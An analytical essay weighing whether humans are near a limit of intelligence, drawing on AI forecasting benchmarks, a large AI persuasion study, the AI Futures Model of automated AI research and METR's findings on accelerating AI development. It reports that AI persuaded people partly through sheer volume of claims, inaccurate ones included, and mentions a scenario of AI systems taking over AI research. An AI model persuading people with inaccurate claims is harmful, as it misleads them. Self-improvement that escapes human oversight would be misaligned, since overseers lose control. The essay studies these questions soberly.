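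Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that beat the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't pass either. The correction is necessary because 527 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 26 winners by luck, but it also makes a small, real advantage very hard to detect.

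Good Judgment offers a weak counterexample. It says that before the Federal Reserve's decision in September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system was below 90. The Fed did cut rates, but on a single question a forecast of 100 per cent beats one of 92 per cent by only 0.0064 in squared error.

The people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look at most four months ahead. Its scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so a bot that constantly checks the news has an advantage even if its judgement is no better.

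Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds, but barely. AI systems have gone from clearly worse than the best people to about equal in a little over a year, and nobody has yet shown that they meaningfully outperform a good human team with tools. However, parity doesn't support the reason behind the prediction, which is that people are near the limit. If that's true, AI systems should soon stop improving, but they haven't been at this level long enough for anyone to tell whether they will.

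### How predictable the world is

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves makes the best statistical case that forecasters are near a limit. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on cinema takings. The simple models may already have captured most of what anyone could predict.

Alexander replies that sports are unusually unpredictable, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a squared error of 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by 0.04, to 0.21, which is what a perfect forecaster would average on events that each have a 70 per cent chance. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, the Pros improved on 0.25 by 0.13, to about 0.12. So the average irreducible error on those questions can't be much more than 0.12,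 and it could be anywhere from there down to nearly zero.

Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the Pros 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. To estimate where machines might stop, he assumes they will improve on people as much as earlier advances did, and gets 56, 65 or 85 depending on the advance. The highest figure comes from the three-pawn gap in chess. If a market of good forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that will happen, machines at these three levels would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent.

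Alexander admits that several of his figures are guesses, and it isn't clear why progress in forecasting should match progress in chess. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that machines will go far beyond the best humans. His calculation is most useful for showing that even a very large lead on his scale could look modest in any one forecast.

Most of the present gains seem to come from speed and quantity of work. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The author thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long. If so, an AI can match people's accuracy even if its judgement is worse.

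People and machines may differ more on harder kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, and that nobody had properly tested long-range forecasts. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year.

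### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant study and includes four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

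| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their small improvement could have been due to chance. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI.

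In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested where the AI's lead came from. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of people and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This correlation is based on only 13 group averages,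 but together with the result from the slowed-down AI, it is good evidence that the lead came from speed and quantity rather than better judgement of what to say.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The setting also favoured the AI. The participants were paid to read its messages, the persuaders were strangers to them, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Human persuaders might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

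So the study refutes the idea that expert humans are at the limit of persuasion by text, but it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't seriously acting against one's interests. It also doesn't conflict with Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate. They meant precise control over one person, whereas a campaigner needs only to shift the average across many people.

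The reader, rather than the persuader, may set a ceiling here. Between 12 and 37 claims, each doubling in the number of claims went with about 2.6 more points of persuasion, so returns diminished. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 4 words a second, people need about eight of the conversation's 14 minutes to read them, so even an infinitely fast persuader couldn't get twice as many words across in the same time. To gain much more than another two or three points, it would have to choose its words better.

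## How forecasts of superintelligence use speed and human differences

Forecasts of superintelligence rely on estimates of quantities that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how much better the best researchers are than ordinary ones and how quickly a machine could get from an ordinary researcher's level to the best researchers' level. A prominent example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

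### A model built on research taste

In the model, a leading AI company goes through three stages. In the first, AI systems become good enough to replace all the company's programmers. In the second, they catch up with its best researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, the company no longer needs human researchers, and the systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence assumed in the model.

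Human differences enter through taste. In the model's usual setting, a top researcher is about three standard deviations above the median researcher and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The model also assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, at least near the human range:

taste = 3.7^(*s*/3)

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median. One standard deviation makes a researcher about 55 per cent better. Hanania, who doubted that an IQ of 160 was any more use than 120 on hard problems, would expect the curve to flatten. A survey of 12 people suggested that it stays fairly steady between the median and the top researcher. That is a tiny sample, and nobody can survey people about researchers better than any who exist.

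The speed at which AIs run plays a smaller part. The group's earlier model required a superhuman researcher to match the company's best people if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The new model drops that requirement. It treats computing power for experiments as the main constraint, so by Amdahl's law, thinking faster between experiments speeds up research only a little. For programming, the model implies that making coders ten times as fast is worth about as much as having 100 times as many at normal speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants to examine serial speed more closely because the model doesn't yet treat it as a possible bottleneck.

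The inputs vary a good deal in quality:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Length of coding task that AI can complete | Measurements by METR |
| How quickly AI taste improves | Estimate from AI's past progress through the human range on other tasks |
| Top researchers compared with typical ones | Surveys and judgement |
| Task length at which AI could replace all programmers | Guess |
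| Height of the limits of intelligence | Assumption |

Revising these guesses can change the forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace all programmers. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he cut that to one year. This change and faster measured progress moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

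### Changing one number

Once AI systems do all the research, the speed of what follows depends largely on whether each doubling of their research productivity takes less time than the last. If only their taste improves, the model gives the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one as

*b* = 2^(*h*/*t* − 1)

where *h* reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and *t* how quickly taste improves. The median values are 0.315 and 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take about a year. In 38 per cent of the simulations *b* is below 1, and the doublings speed up.

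The advantage of top researchers affects *t*. If taste grows exponentially with standard deviations, *t* should be proportional to the logarithm of that advantage. Keeping everything else the same then gives:

| Top researcher's advantage over the median | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 76% longer |
| 3.7 times | about 20% longer |
| 5.3 times | about the same |
| 10 times | 18% shorter |

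So the forecast can change qualitatively if the best researchers are six times as good as typical ones rather than four, and nobody knows the figure that precisely. The calculation leaves out growth in computing power and further gains in programming, both of which speed up progress in the full model.

When *b* is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − *b*. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.82, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. Growth can't continue this way indefinitely, and in the model it stops because intelligence has limits.

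The model therefore contains a ceiling, but the AI Futures Project finds that it usually has little effect before the model reaches superintelligence. The effect is small because the ceiling is set well above the human level. Someone who agreed with Chollet that people are already near the limit could use a much lower ceiling in the same equations and get no superintelligence.

### Definitions borrowed from human ranks

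The model also uses human differences to define its "superintelligent AI researcher". The AI's lead over the top human researcher, measured in standard deviations, must be twice that researcher's lead over the median. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above, and by the formula for taste it is then about 50 times as good as a median researcher.

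On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that far up. That is more people than any company could employ, so the project ranks the machine among researchers drawn from an imagined, endless supply of parallel Earths. The problem is a milder version of the one with an IQ of 10,000. The method also assumes that human ability has no maximum. If Grace is right that very able people have less damaged copies of one design, a researcher with no damage might be the best that any number of Earths could produce. A machine that did better would outrank everyone, and the method couldn't show by how much.

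For superintelligence in general, the project applies the same rule to virtually all cognitive tasks, replacing the median researcher with the median professional. But the best person's lead depends on how many people do the job. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above average, so the machine would have to be 9.3 above. With a million people, those figures rise to about 4.8 and more than 14. To keep the requirement from changing with the number of people in each job, the project imagines that everyone who has taken the SAT trained professionally for every task.

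The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses the 90th-percentile professional in its definition of general AI. Someone at that rank is only 1.3 standard deviations above the median and, by the model's formula, would have about 75 per cent better research taste than the median professional. Such people exist, so forecasters can compare a machine with them. But a date for general AI under that definition is not a date for superintelligence, which may come much later, or never if there is a ceiling between the two.

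### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's drawing of Einstein beside the village idiot implies that a steadily improving machine should spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it almost at once. AI Impacts has looked at how long the passage took on particular tasks:

| Task | Levels | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 50 years |
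| Go | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Progress in chess was almost exactly the opposite of what the drawing suggests. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs played like human beginners, with a rating of roughly 800, almost as soon as they could play at all. They then took about 49 years to pass the best human rating of 2,882. The dates imply that they passed it around 2009. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end point would shorten the period to about 37 years, which is still slow.

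Progress in classifying photographs fits the drawing better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then 3 years to reach the level of a trained one. But an untrained person can already recognize most objects, so the human range on this task may be narrow.

The number of years AI takes to pass through the range of human ability is also a poor measure of how wide that range is. Few people worked on computer chess in the 1960s, and their computers were slow, whereas companies now spend billions of dollars on improving AI. AI has moved through the human range faster in recent years. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel arguing that wherever developers can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice, as in competitive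 programming, the models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. AI forecasting systems caught up with the best human forecasters in little more than a year, but in that time they crossed only the top part of the human range.

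A few years is fast by the standards of chess, but it isn't "almost at once". Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his drawing is about general intelligence and a chess program has only one skill. But then fast progress on single tasks doesn't support his drawing either.

The AI Futures Project uses data like these to estimate how quickly research taste will improve. If taste is more like chess than like sorting photographs, the project's value for *t* is too high and the takeoff it forecasts is too fast. Taste is harder to practise than either, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a direction was good.

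### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 Naam calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A simple sum shows what such a figure means. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further *k* units. Those produce *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

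1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The loop sustains itself only when *k* reaches 1. On this simplified picture, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2 by Naam's estimate, so each unit of progress from people and extra chips grows to between 1.11 and 1.25 units. The AI Futures Project's median values are far closer to the threshold, since taste would have to improve only 27 per cent faster for the doublings to stop slowing down. The two calculations are not of exactly the same loop, but the disagreement is still large.

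Naam's reason is that improving AI has diminishing returns at every step, including the use of parallel agents, which he wrote about in October. He also thinks AI is much further from doing research alone than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. On tasks of about 15 minutes they succeeded 80 per cent of the time, whereas METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could achieve that rate on three-hour coding tasks. A graph from Anthropic showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

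In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam returned to this gap in November with newer data. He put the 80 per cent level at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and found that extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of that discrepancy comes from differences among people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to 10 times faster. If OpenAI's times are for experts, this could explain a factor of 10, leaving a gap of about threefold.

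None of this implies a ceiling on cognition. If a machine's ability grew with the logarithm of the research put into it, returns would diminish severely, but ability would still rise without limit. A machine could also improve itself explosively and then reach a ceiling, as happens in the AI Futures Project's simulations when *b* is below 1. Naam himself says that narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics. Yudkowsky also separates the questions. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

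Speed still limits the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. If building each new generation took at least a month, there could be at most 12 generations a year. Even if each doubled the ability of the last, ability would grow at most 4,096-fold in a year.

### What METR's findings change

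Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The best reply to Naam was METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

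One of Naam's arguments in September was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that public models alone could support this argument, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. He says it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam couldn't have seen, are included.

The findings surprised the AI Futures Project too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They now expect an AI that matches the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste also predicts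 its arrival by the end of that year. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure moves the median arrival date forward to February.

In the median simulation of that kind, AI had the taste of a typical researcher by September 2026, which is doubtful. When researchers tested whether leading models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced colleagues would prefer, most models did about as well as chance, and Claude Fable 5 was only slightly better. A model with a typical researcher's taste ought to predict some of these preferences, even though that isn't the same as choosing good experiments. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

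Other sceptics doubt the cause of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also use extra chips for experiments, and outsiders can't check how much that matters. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts to the public report by saying that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

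The report also contains some evidence on how far faster work speeds up progress. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's progress only doubled. People tend to overestimate such gains, but if the staff's estimate is even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not lead to faster progress on models.

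We can use the sum for the loop to estimate roughly how far METR's result counts against Naam. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, then 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) is 1.7 and *k* is about 0.41, so the loop would need to be only 2.4 times stronger for *k* to reach 1. But METR gives a wide range for the total speed-up, from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, *k* would be 0.19 at the bottom of that range, which is consistent with Naam's view, and 0.62 at the top. All three values of *k* are below 1. Lifland and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes over work that people still do, while Naam expects each further gain to be harder to achieve than the last. We can't tell from a single year of acceleration at one company which effect will be larger.
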